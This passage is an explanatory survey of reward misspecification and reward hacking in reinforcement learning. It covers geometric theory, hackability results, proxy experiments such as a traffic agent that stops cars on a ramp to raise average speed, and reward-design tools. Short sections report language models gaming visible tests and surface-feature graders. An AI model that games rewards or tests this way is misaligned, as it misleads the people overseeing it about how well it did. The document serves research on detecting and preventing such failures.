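An agent that learns to drive cleanly and later learns to grind earns more proxy reward after each change, but its true return rises by 347 points after the first and falls by 37 after the second. A designer who stopped watching after the first change would conclude that the coefficient was fine.

Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. They represent each policy as a point given by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. In a finite MDP, these points form the convex polytope described earlier, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function defines a direction in this polytope, and policies further in that direction have higher returns.

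Changing the coefficients changes the direction of the reward vector. Suppose that progress and avoiding contact are perpendicular vectors of equal length. A reward that weights them equally points at 45° to progress. A reward that gives avoiding contact half the weight of progress points at about 27°, so the two rewards are about 18° apart.

Suppose an agent starts somewhere inside the solid, perhaps by acting at random, and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and the true return rises too if the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart. Eventually the agent reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the true return.

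Moving along the face can lower the true return only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. Suppose the proxy is 20° from the perpendicular and the true reward is 30° from the proxy, on the far side of the perpendicular. Before the agent reaches the face, each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.87 to the true return. Along the face, each unit adds 0.34 to the proxy return and subtracts 0.17 from the true return. If the rewards were 10° apart, each unit along the face would add 0.17 to the true return.

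The agent usually reaches several faces of the feasible region in turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return never rises faster later in the path than it did earlier. The angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the agent's direction of travel therefore shrinks along the path, so a smaller error in the reward is enough to make further optimisation reduce the true return. Real training algorithms follow this path only roughly.

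### How often does it fall?

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how common the pattern is using environments small enough to solve by calculation: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and environments with random transitions. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated the first as the true reward, and blended in more and more of the second to make ten proxies. They varied the strength of optimisation by changing how random the policy was, from an agent that acts almost at random to one that nearly always takes the best action for the proxy.

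The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs, though most of the falls were probably small. In further tests on random environments, the fitted average fall grew from about 0.3% of the gap between the worst and best policies at discount factors near 0 to about 1% at discount factors near 1. These averages include runs with no fall. Falls were also larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, but the number of states made no clear difference.

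The 19.3% figure shows that the pattern can occur without special circumstances. It does not estimate the risk for a racing car, because nobody chooses racing coefficients by blending random rewards. It also leaves out proxies that fail in other ways, because a run in which the true return never rose much does not count as a fall.

### Stopping early

A designer who doesn't know the true reward may still know roughly how wrong the proxy could be. Karwowski and colleagues turn this knowledge into a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The designer stops training as soon as

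(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin θ × (the greatest possible rate of gain)

For θ = 30°, the threshold is 0.5 of the greatest rate. In the example above, the proxy return rises along the face at only 0.34 of the greatest rate, so the agent stops when it reaches the face. For θ = 10°, the threshold is 0.17, so the agent continues along the face.

A designer could apply this to a coefficient. Suppose the proxy weights progress and contact equally, and the designer is confident that the right weight for contact is between half and twice the proxy's value. If the two terms are again perpendicular and equally long, both extremes are about 18° from the proxy. Training should then stop when the rate of gain drops below about 32% of its maximum.

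The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it is pessimistic because it stops the agent as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy would start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in grids with a cliff. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss.

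The guarantee holds only if θ is an upper bound. If the designer underestimates it, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The designer also has to estimate occupancy measures, which takes a lot of computation and is imprecise in an environment as large as a racing game. Finding θ requires some evidence about the true reward, such as expert judgements of sample behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues suggest gathering such evidence whenever the rule halts optimisation, then correcting the proxy and continuing.

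### Is any proxy safe for every policy?

A stronger requirement is that raising the proxy return should never lower the true return, whatever path the training takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so two policies may score equally under one reward but differently under the other.

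Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the clean kitchen.

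Skalse and colleagues prove that this safety disappears once the agent may choose from all policies, including partly random ones. An unhackable proxy must then either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, moving in some third direction raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and inside the solid there is always room for a small step that way. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also leave room to move in every direction.

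Under the theorem, reward functions with wall penalties of 100 and 101 are hackable with respect to each other if a racing car's progress and wall contact can vary independently. Hackability therefore doesn't show whether an error in a coefficient is harmless or disastrous.

The result changes if the agent has only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that does not just copy its ranking of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that disagrees with it and stops where two policies first tie. If only the penalty changes, the first tie occurs at a break-even coefficient.

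Every fixed penalty between about 1.06 and 2 ranks the four driving styles from the earlier example in the same order. Penalties of 1.2 and 3 are a hackable pair because they rank novice driving and parking in opposite orders, but both rank clean driving first. A designer who needs only the best policy to be right can therefore use many hackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and suggest limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

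An inaccurate simulator creates a similar problem even when the reward is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if two models of an environment rank policies differently, any large enough set of policies contains a pair that the models rank in opposite orders. An agent could therefore learn to exploit an error in the simulated tyres.

### Leaving something out of the reward

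Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but rewards a robot for only some of them. The robot has limited resources, so it can't raise every attribute indefinitely. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because lowering it always frees resources for the rewarded ones.

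One example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community equally. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. At that limit, the higher a quantity already is, the more the others must fall for it to rise further. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement shifts resources towards them. The total rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

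If the reward instead included diversity and well-being at half their proper weight, the site would end with about 3.2 of each and 6.3 of each of the other two quantities. The total would be 19, which is a loss of 5%, compared with 29% when the reward leaves them out. The error does little damage here because the agent can trade small amounts of one quantity for another. In the racing example, the agent had only a few policies to choose from, so a 10% change in the penalty was enough to switch it from clean driving to grinding.

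Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person, which is typical when further increases in an attribute add less value or take more resources. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. In the website example, the loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

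Their model has two remedies. The robot can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, if it is able to, or the person can keep updating the reward. Updating the reward works if the robot never wastes resources, the person always rewards the attributes that currently matter most, and the world changes slowly enough for the person to keep up.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested how learning algorithms respond to faulty rewards as agents become more capable. They built nine proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, and measured both the proxy and the true reward.

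Larger networks lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. In four cases the fall was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour. The results differed across the three kinds of misspecification described earlier.

| Error in the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong coefficients | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

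The one harmful misweighting penalised lane changes too little. The proxies that gave too little weight to hard acceleration, harm to health from COVID-19, or smooth flying did not make the outcome worse as the networks grew.

This fits the idea that misweighted rewards often do less damage than rewards that measure the wrong thing, but nine proxies are far too few to establish it. Pan and colleagues built the proxies by hand and chose the size of each error. The table also covers only the effect of network size. It lists too small a penalty for jerky movement in Riverraid as harmless, but when they trained the agent for longer with that penalty, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

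Another reason for caution comes from a separate part of the study, in which one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward relative to other policies. For the two traffic misweightings, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 labelled policies were problematic, although the table lists only one of these proxies as harmful.

### The car that stopped merging

In the clearest case of a sudden fall in performance on the true objective, cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. The agent controlled some cars, and a model of human driving controlled the rest. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed.

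Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the people in those cars never got to work. The average speed rose because the more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

Someone who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such failures by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of the detectors they report in detail did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

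The other failures were less obvious. In the COVID-19 simulation, a proxy that left out political cost led larger networks to impose restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but people might not have accepted it. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy measured health risk and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but the safer treatment was more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues priced a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit at $1,350, so about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on whose objective is treated as the true one.

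### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In most of these experiments, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even when optimising the proxy did harm. The correlation was lower among trained agents than among agents early in training. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

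This definition ignores small reversals in the ranking of policies, which Skalse and colleagues' definition counts. It also leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure departs from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy with χ² = 1 must gain at least 0.5 on the true reward. With χ² = 4, the same proxy gain guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25. The result assumes that the new policy never takes an action in a state where the base policy never would.

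Human drivers rarely wait on a ramp indefinitely, so a policy that does is far from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues discourage such departures by subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return. They tested this in Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes environments. In the diabetes environment, they reversed the original roles, making cost the proxy and health the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and diabetes.

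| Policy | Traffic | COVID-19 | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy but kept close to the base policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was much worse than not training at all. Keeping the agent close to the base policy recovered most of the possible improvement on the traffic and diabetes tasks but little on the COVID-19 task. The method adds another coefficient, which sets the size of the χ² penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values and report results for the best one, but a designer without access to the true reward could not identify that value so easily.

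It also matters which differences from the base policy the penalty covers. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step differs little from the base policy in its individual actions, but after many steps it can leave the patient's glucose level far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only differences in actions, they found no real improvement over the base policy in the COVID-19 and diabetes environments.

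Later researchers still use these environments. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from proxies that lead to very poor behaviour and learn a correction from people's preferences between pairs of runs, one from the trained agent and one from a reference policy. They argue that correcting the reward for a few transitions may be enough. In their tests, this took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses the traffic and pandemic simulations, and trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with its correlation with the proxy. Both studies support the finding that the proxies fail under thorough optimisation, but neither tests whether misweighting is generally less harmful than measuring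 the wrong thing.

### When greater skill helps

More capable agents can also do better on the true reward. GT Sophy stopped being timid around other cars partly because it became better at driving near them. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. (Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned a high proxy reward.)

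Recent work on language models finds both effects. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding models' scores on tests they can see and on hidden tests of the same software. Strong and weak models do almost equally well on the visible tests, but stronger models do better on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores is smaller for stronger models but does not disappear. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes against a weak automatic grader of medical answers. The larger models also scored higher with a panel of stronger graders. However, the panel rejected a growing share of the points that the weak grader newly awarded during training, and this share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

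More capable models can also benefit more from a better reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a better reward improved average results at every model size, and the gains were greater for larger models. But a reward that checked only the outcome still had the wrong effect on average at the largest size, 32 billion parameters.

The true reward may also stay flat. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of very strong optimisation depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often the proxy is extremely wrong.

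A designer can often tell whether a more skilled agent would do better by comparing the agent's proxy reward with that of an example of the intended behaviour. The example could come from a human driver or a hand-written controller, but the designer must score it with the same discount factor and starting conditions as in training. If the agent earns less than the example, it has not yet found the best policy for the proxy, and more training or a larger network may help. If it earns more, there is no reason to expect further optimisation to bring the intended behaviour back.

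The novice that parks under a fixed wall penalty of 3 earns less reward than it would by driving cleanly, so it needs practice or an easier start. The designer has to change the reward for the agent that grinds along the wall under a penalty of 0.5, because that agent earns more than clean driving would. Comparing an agent's reward with that of clean driving can still miss a third policy that earns more than both. In the traffic simulation, a small network that merged badly would have scored below a good human driver. The designer might then have replaced it with a larger network that scored higher by stopping on the ramp.

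## How do designers choose coefficients, and how often do they get them wrong?

Designers mostly choose coefficients by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change a weight and train again. In a controlled study of people with training in reinforcement learning, about half produced a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted, even though the task used a small grid. Careful teams add further tests after training. Newer tools compare a reward with human preferences before training, or use language models to search for one.

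### Thirty people and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% said by trial and error. They then gave 30 people, most of them PhD students with experience of reinforcement learning, one hour to train an agent on a task called Hungry Thirsty.

The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants chose these numbers, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings.

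One correct reward gives the agent 1 point whenever it isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. They tried about four different rewards each.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating its optimal policy, so poor training could not affect the result. The participants' rewards led to the right policy 83% of the time when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners.

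One of the failed rewards gave −0.05 points for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.45 points per step. By a rough calculation, walking to food three steps away, eating until thirsty and coming back earns about 0.6 points per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent gets thirsty before it arrives on 61% of its trips and the average falls to a little under 0.4, so it does better to stay hungry beside the water. The same participant had told the researchers that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would rather collect it at the water.

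In total, 83% of participants set the reward values by judging how good it was to be in each state. Only 30% mentioned cumulative reward, which is what the agent maximises. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also looked for rewards that worked with one algorithm but not with others, which they call overfitting. They trained new agents on the rewards each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They included only the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had tried but not submitted a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward with which the agent avoided hunger for an average of about 28 steps per 200-step training episode,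 and submitted one with which the average was 0.2 steps.

The 68% figure depends on a fairly loose definition. The required difference comes to only four steps per episode, and a final choice counts as overfitted if it loses under any one of the three algorithms. The test also leaves out the algorithm the participant had used, so it doesn't show that the final reward suited that algorithm better.

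Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment in which Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with the same algorithm at different discount factors. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger over all of training. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward kept the agent from hunger for about 6 steps per episode at γ = 0.99 and about 47 at γ = 0.8. Because the score covers all of training, a reward can score badly just because the agent learns slowly, even if the reward's optimal policy is right. Either way, a designer who copies coefficients into a project with another discount factor or algorithm can't expect them to work equally well.

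All this evidence comes from one grid, and the participants had only an hour. But they started with the true objective already written as a formula, an advantage most designers lack.

### How Sony AI chose which agents would race

Wurman and colleagues had more time and could consult professional drivers. They tuned GT Sophy's reward weights by hand for each track and also changed which terms the reward included. For example, they left out a tyre-slip penalty at Sarthe that they used on the other two tracks. But they did not use the reward to choose which version of the agent would race. Even after training had converged, the agent kept changing in small ways, so a later version might be slightly better at passing on a straight and slightly worse in a chicane.

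Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies and narrowed them down in stages. They first kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time, collisions and time off course, then tested these in prepared situations, such as race starts and passes on a straight. A committee studied the scores, plots and videos and picked a small group, which raced each other in a tournament scored like the real event. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the best candidates, and the team considered their opinions in making the decision.

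This selection adds a second check on whether an experienced driver found the agent fair, which no term in the reward measured. The committee could also reject a fast policy for one kind of bad behaviour, whereas in a weighted sum enough progress makes up for any penalty.

Designers can only choose from the policies that training has produced, though. Wurman and colleagues had to try many variations of the reward before the test drivers accepted the agent's behaviour at the crowded start at Sarthe. The agent used one policy for the first 2,100 metres of the October race and a slightly more competitive one after that. It used the starting policy throughout a friendly rematch immediately afterwards, with similar results, so the switch may not have mattered much.

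### Comparing a reward with a person's preferences

A designer can find some mistakes without training an agent at all. Given several recorded runs, known as trajectories, the designer can calculate the return of each one under a proposed reward and see whether a person would put them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

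σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Suppose a car earns 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, but a person would probably prefer to leave it parked. The successful trip, the parked car, the certain crash and the unreliable car make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It rises to 1 if the crash penalty exceeds 90, the same threshold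 as in Knox and colleagues' break-even calculation.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, although some errors matter more than others. A designer might rank the four driving styles from the section on penalty size, from best to worst, as clean driving, grinding along the wall, a novice's attempt to drive, and parking. A fixed penalty of 0.5 per step of contact reverses only the top two styles, and a penalty of 3 reverses only the bottom two. Both rewards score 0.67, but only the one with the 0.5 penalty makes grinding the best policy. The designer therefore needs to see which pairs are wrong as well as the score.

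Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, if the trajectories never end and start from the same distribution of states. If the trajectories are cut short, shaping can change the coefficient.

The choice of trajectories also matters, because the coefficient can't reveal a weak wall penalty if none of them contains wall contact. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards, or from human demonstrations. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories agreed closely with scores from 1,200.

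### Does the coefficient help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When participants saw only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of the trajectories matches the expert's, and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. The "expert" ranking came from the same task measure that decided which agents were better, so the coefficient was about as informative as it could be. A real expert would be less consistent and would need time to rank the trajectories.

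In a harder follow-up study in 2026, Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft should touch down between two flags. All 11 could see the returns of the recorded landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The reported spread for the group of five implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. Agents trained on the environment's standard reward landed every time, so even the people who saw the coefficient fell well short of what was possible. Those six adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other five.

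### Learning weights for Gran Turismo

Manual tuning was still laborious, so Muslimani and colleagues next used an algorithm to find the weights. A small change in a weight usually leaves the number of correctly ranked pairs the same, so that number gives no direction for improving the weights step by step. They instead optimized a smooth function of the difference between the two returns in each pair.

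Researchers working with Gran Turismo 7 kept most of the reward weights at their default values and learned one or two at a time. For a fast driving style, they labelled 1,429 pairs of recorded drives by lap time. Lap time is too sparse to be a good training reward, but they could use it to set a coefficient. For aggressive and timid styles, they used 118 pairs ranked by collisions, time off the track and similar measures.

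| Style | Progress | Overtaking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 7.0 | Default | Default |
| Aggressive | Default | 2.7 | Almost 0 |
| Timid | Default | 0 | 2.4 |

The fast agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap of Sarthe over 552 cars, compared with 276.0 for agents with the default reward. With the other weights unchanged, every penalty was only a seventh as large relative to progress. If the researchers also left the bonus for random actions unchanged, the agents explored less, which may account for some of the gain.

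The aggressive agents collided more and left the track more often than agents with the default reward, but they did not finish in significantly better positions. The timid agents collided less and finished further back. For every reward, the researchers selected the trained policies that best showed the intended style, so the comparison is fair, but the results reflect this selection as well as the weights.

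The weights depended on the fitting method as well as the preferences. When Muslimani and colleagues used the standard method for learning from preferences to fit the progress weight to the same lap-time data, they got 0.5 instead of 7.0, and the agents were slower than with the default.

### Language models that write the reward

Other researchers automate the whole cycle of trial and error. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes 16 candidate rewards as computer programs. The system trains an agent on each reward and scores the agent with a fitness function, a measure of success that the user supplies. GPT-4 then receives the best reward with a summary of how training went and writes 16 new versions. Each search lasts five rounds and trains 80 agents, and Ma and colleagues repeated the search five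 times for each task.

Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The comparison uses the same fitness function that guided Eureka's search, and the human designers may also have cared about other things, such as smooth movement.

The summary given to GPT-4 lists the value of each reward term at several points during training. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. A single score shows that a reward failed, but not which term was too weak or which one the agent had ignored.

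Eureka can't be used without a fitness function, and nobody has a formula for good racing. Ma and colleagues, a separate team despite the shared surname, replaced the formula with the preferences of a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round of their system has five steps:

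1. A language model writes ten rewards, each a weighted sum of simple terms.
2. The system keeps the five with the highest trajectory alignment coefficients, based on preferences from earlier rounds.
3. It trains an agent on each of the five.
4. The vision-language model compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and the system picks the overall winner.
5. A person watches the winner and writes comments, which the language model uses to revise the reward.

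The team ran four rounds. A full training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. Each candidate received a fifth of that training, so the 20 candidates together used as much as four full runs. The team then trained the final agent from scratch.

To evaluate the final agents, Ma and colleagues started them last in a field of 20 cars. They used the worst values among five GT Sophy agents as limits on time in contact with other cars and time off the course. They moved any agent that exceeded either limit to last place. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

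| Method | Runs within the limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system without human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The system can thus match a reward that experts refined over years, though most runs fell short of it. The last column somewhat overstates the automated methods' performance because it shows the best of ten runs. The human expert regularly ranks in the top 5% of players, a much lower standard than that of the champions GT Sophy raced in 2021. However, the system used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and much stronger models have since appeared.

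Much also depends on the coefficients. All 200 rewards that the team analysed included terms for progress, collisions and track limits, and most also penalised jerky driving. By adjusting only the coefficients, the team could make nearly all the rewards correlate almost perfectly with the best one. They adjusted two of the weaker rewards in this way and retrained agents on them. Results improved with one reward, but with the other the agents gained places and had more collisions. Two very highly correlated rewards could still produce different behaviour, as in the experiments on correlated proxies in the previous section.

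### Is the judge a new proxy?

Any measure used to choose between rewards becomes a target itself, as the fitness function does in Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues accept that this function may not match what people want, and they tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to run. They showed 20 people videos of two agents, one trained on the reward with the best fitness score and the other on a reward revised through human comments. A large majority preferred the second agent, which ran a little slower but more safely and steadily.

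The vision-language model is a proxy for human judgement in the same way. It agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, while the humans agreed with each other on 79%. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only the video. It sees at most the first three minutes of a race that lasts at least ten minutes, so it would miss any fault that appears later.

The judge is harder to exploit than a reward, at least in this system, because it only picks one agent out of five in each round, whereas reinforcement learning optimises a reward over millions of steps. With more candidates and more rounds, the search would become more likely to find agents that the judge would pick even though they drive badly. Seven out of ten runs without human comments exceeded the limits on collisions or time off course despite using the same judge, so a person's written comments evidently supplied something that the judge's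 choices did not.

The alignment coefficient in step 2 probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues found that it needed about 100 preferences to predict the judge's later choices clearly better than chance, and each round added only ten.

### Checks before, during and after training

Before training, a designer can calculate the return of a few known trajectories: the intended behaviour, a parked car, an early crash, a car that grinds along the wall and one that drives back and forth. The calculation should use the discount factor planned for training. The intended behaviour should have the highest return by a comfortable margin, since a small change to a coefficient or to γ can change the ranking when the returns are close.

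It helps to log each reward term separately during training. When an agent switches from clean driving to grinding along the wall because the wall penalty is too small, its total reward rises, which looks like ordinary improvement. With separate logs, designers can see the wall penalty growing along with progress, from 0.5 points to 10 in the earlier example.

A designer can also train agents at several values of a coefficient to find where behaviour changes. The right spacing depends on the form of the penalty. In the earlier example, the workable range for a fixed penalty ran from 1.05 to 2, so values of 0.3, 1 and 3 would miss it, and 0.5, 1 and 2 would reach only its upper edge. With the squared-speed penalty, the range ran from 0.00064 to 0.02, so steps of a factor of ten would always land inside it. Testing every combination of coefficients quickly becomes impractical, because a reward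 with eight terms has seven free ratios, and five values for each would require 78,125 training runs. Designers therefore usually vary one coefficient at a time, starting with those whose break-even values lie closest to the current setting. If the reward is meant for wider use, Booth and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the most promising settings with a second algorithm.

After training, the designer should judge the agent by something other than the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the true task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. When no formula can state the task, as with sportsmanship, designers need human judges, such as GT Sophy's test drivers. The judges' verdict becomes less independent each time designers adjust a coefficient in response to it, so it helps to reserve some drivers, tracks or statistics for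 a final test.

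## Would a constraint work better than a fixed penalty?

If a designer knows how much wall contact is acceptable, but not how many metres of progress should offset each step of contact, they can set a limit on contact and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty. This avoids much of the search for a coefficient. But the agent may use up all the contact the limit allows, the penalty may oscillate during training, and the limit covers only the events the designer measures.

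### A limit instead of a price

A constrained MDP is a decision problem that maximises one quantity while keeping another below a stated limit. For the racing car, the problem is to

maximise P(π) subject to N(π) ≤ d

where P(π) is expected progress, N(π) is expected contact and d is the limit. In the invented ten-second drives from the section on penalty size, d = 5 allows an average of five steps of contact in every hundred. A test driver could say whether that is too much. The same driver would struggle to say how many metres of progress a step of contact should cost, and the answer wouldn't show how much contact to expect. That also depends on how much the car can gain by touching walls.

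OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may earn most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

Some limits are also hard to choose. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) mention researchers who first trained an agent without limits to find out which values were typical. Roy and Girgis's team avoids this step by limiting only how often an event occurs. For example, a video-game character might have to look at a marker 90% of the time and stay off lava 99% of the time.

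A limit also keeps its meaning when the designer changes the rest of the reward. Doubling the progress reward doubled both the smallest and the largest fixed penalty that worked. With a limit of five contact steps, the same change leaves the best policy unchanged, because every policy's progress reward doubles and its contact stays the same.

### How training sets the penalty

The usual method combines the two quantities into one expression, the Lagrangian:

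L(π, λ) = P(π) − λ(N(π) − d)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent faces an ordinary task with a penalty of λ per step of contact. The training algorithm measures the agent's contact from time to time and adjusts the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[N(π) − d])

Here η is a small step size. Contact above the limit raises λ, and contact below the limit lowers it.

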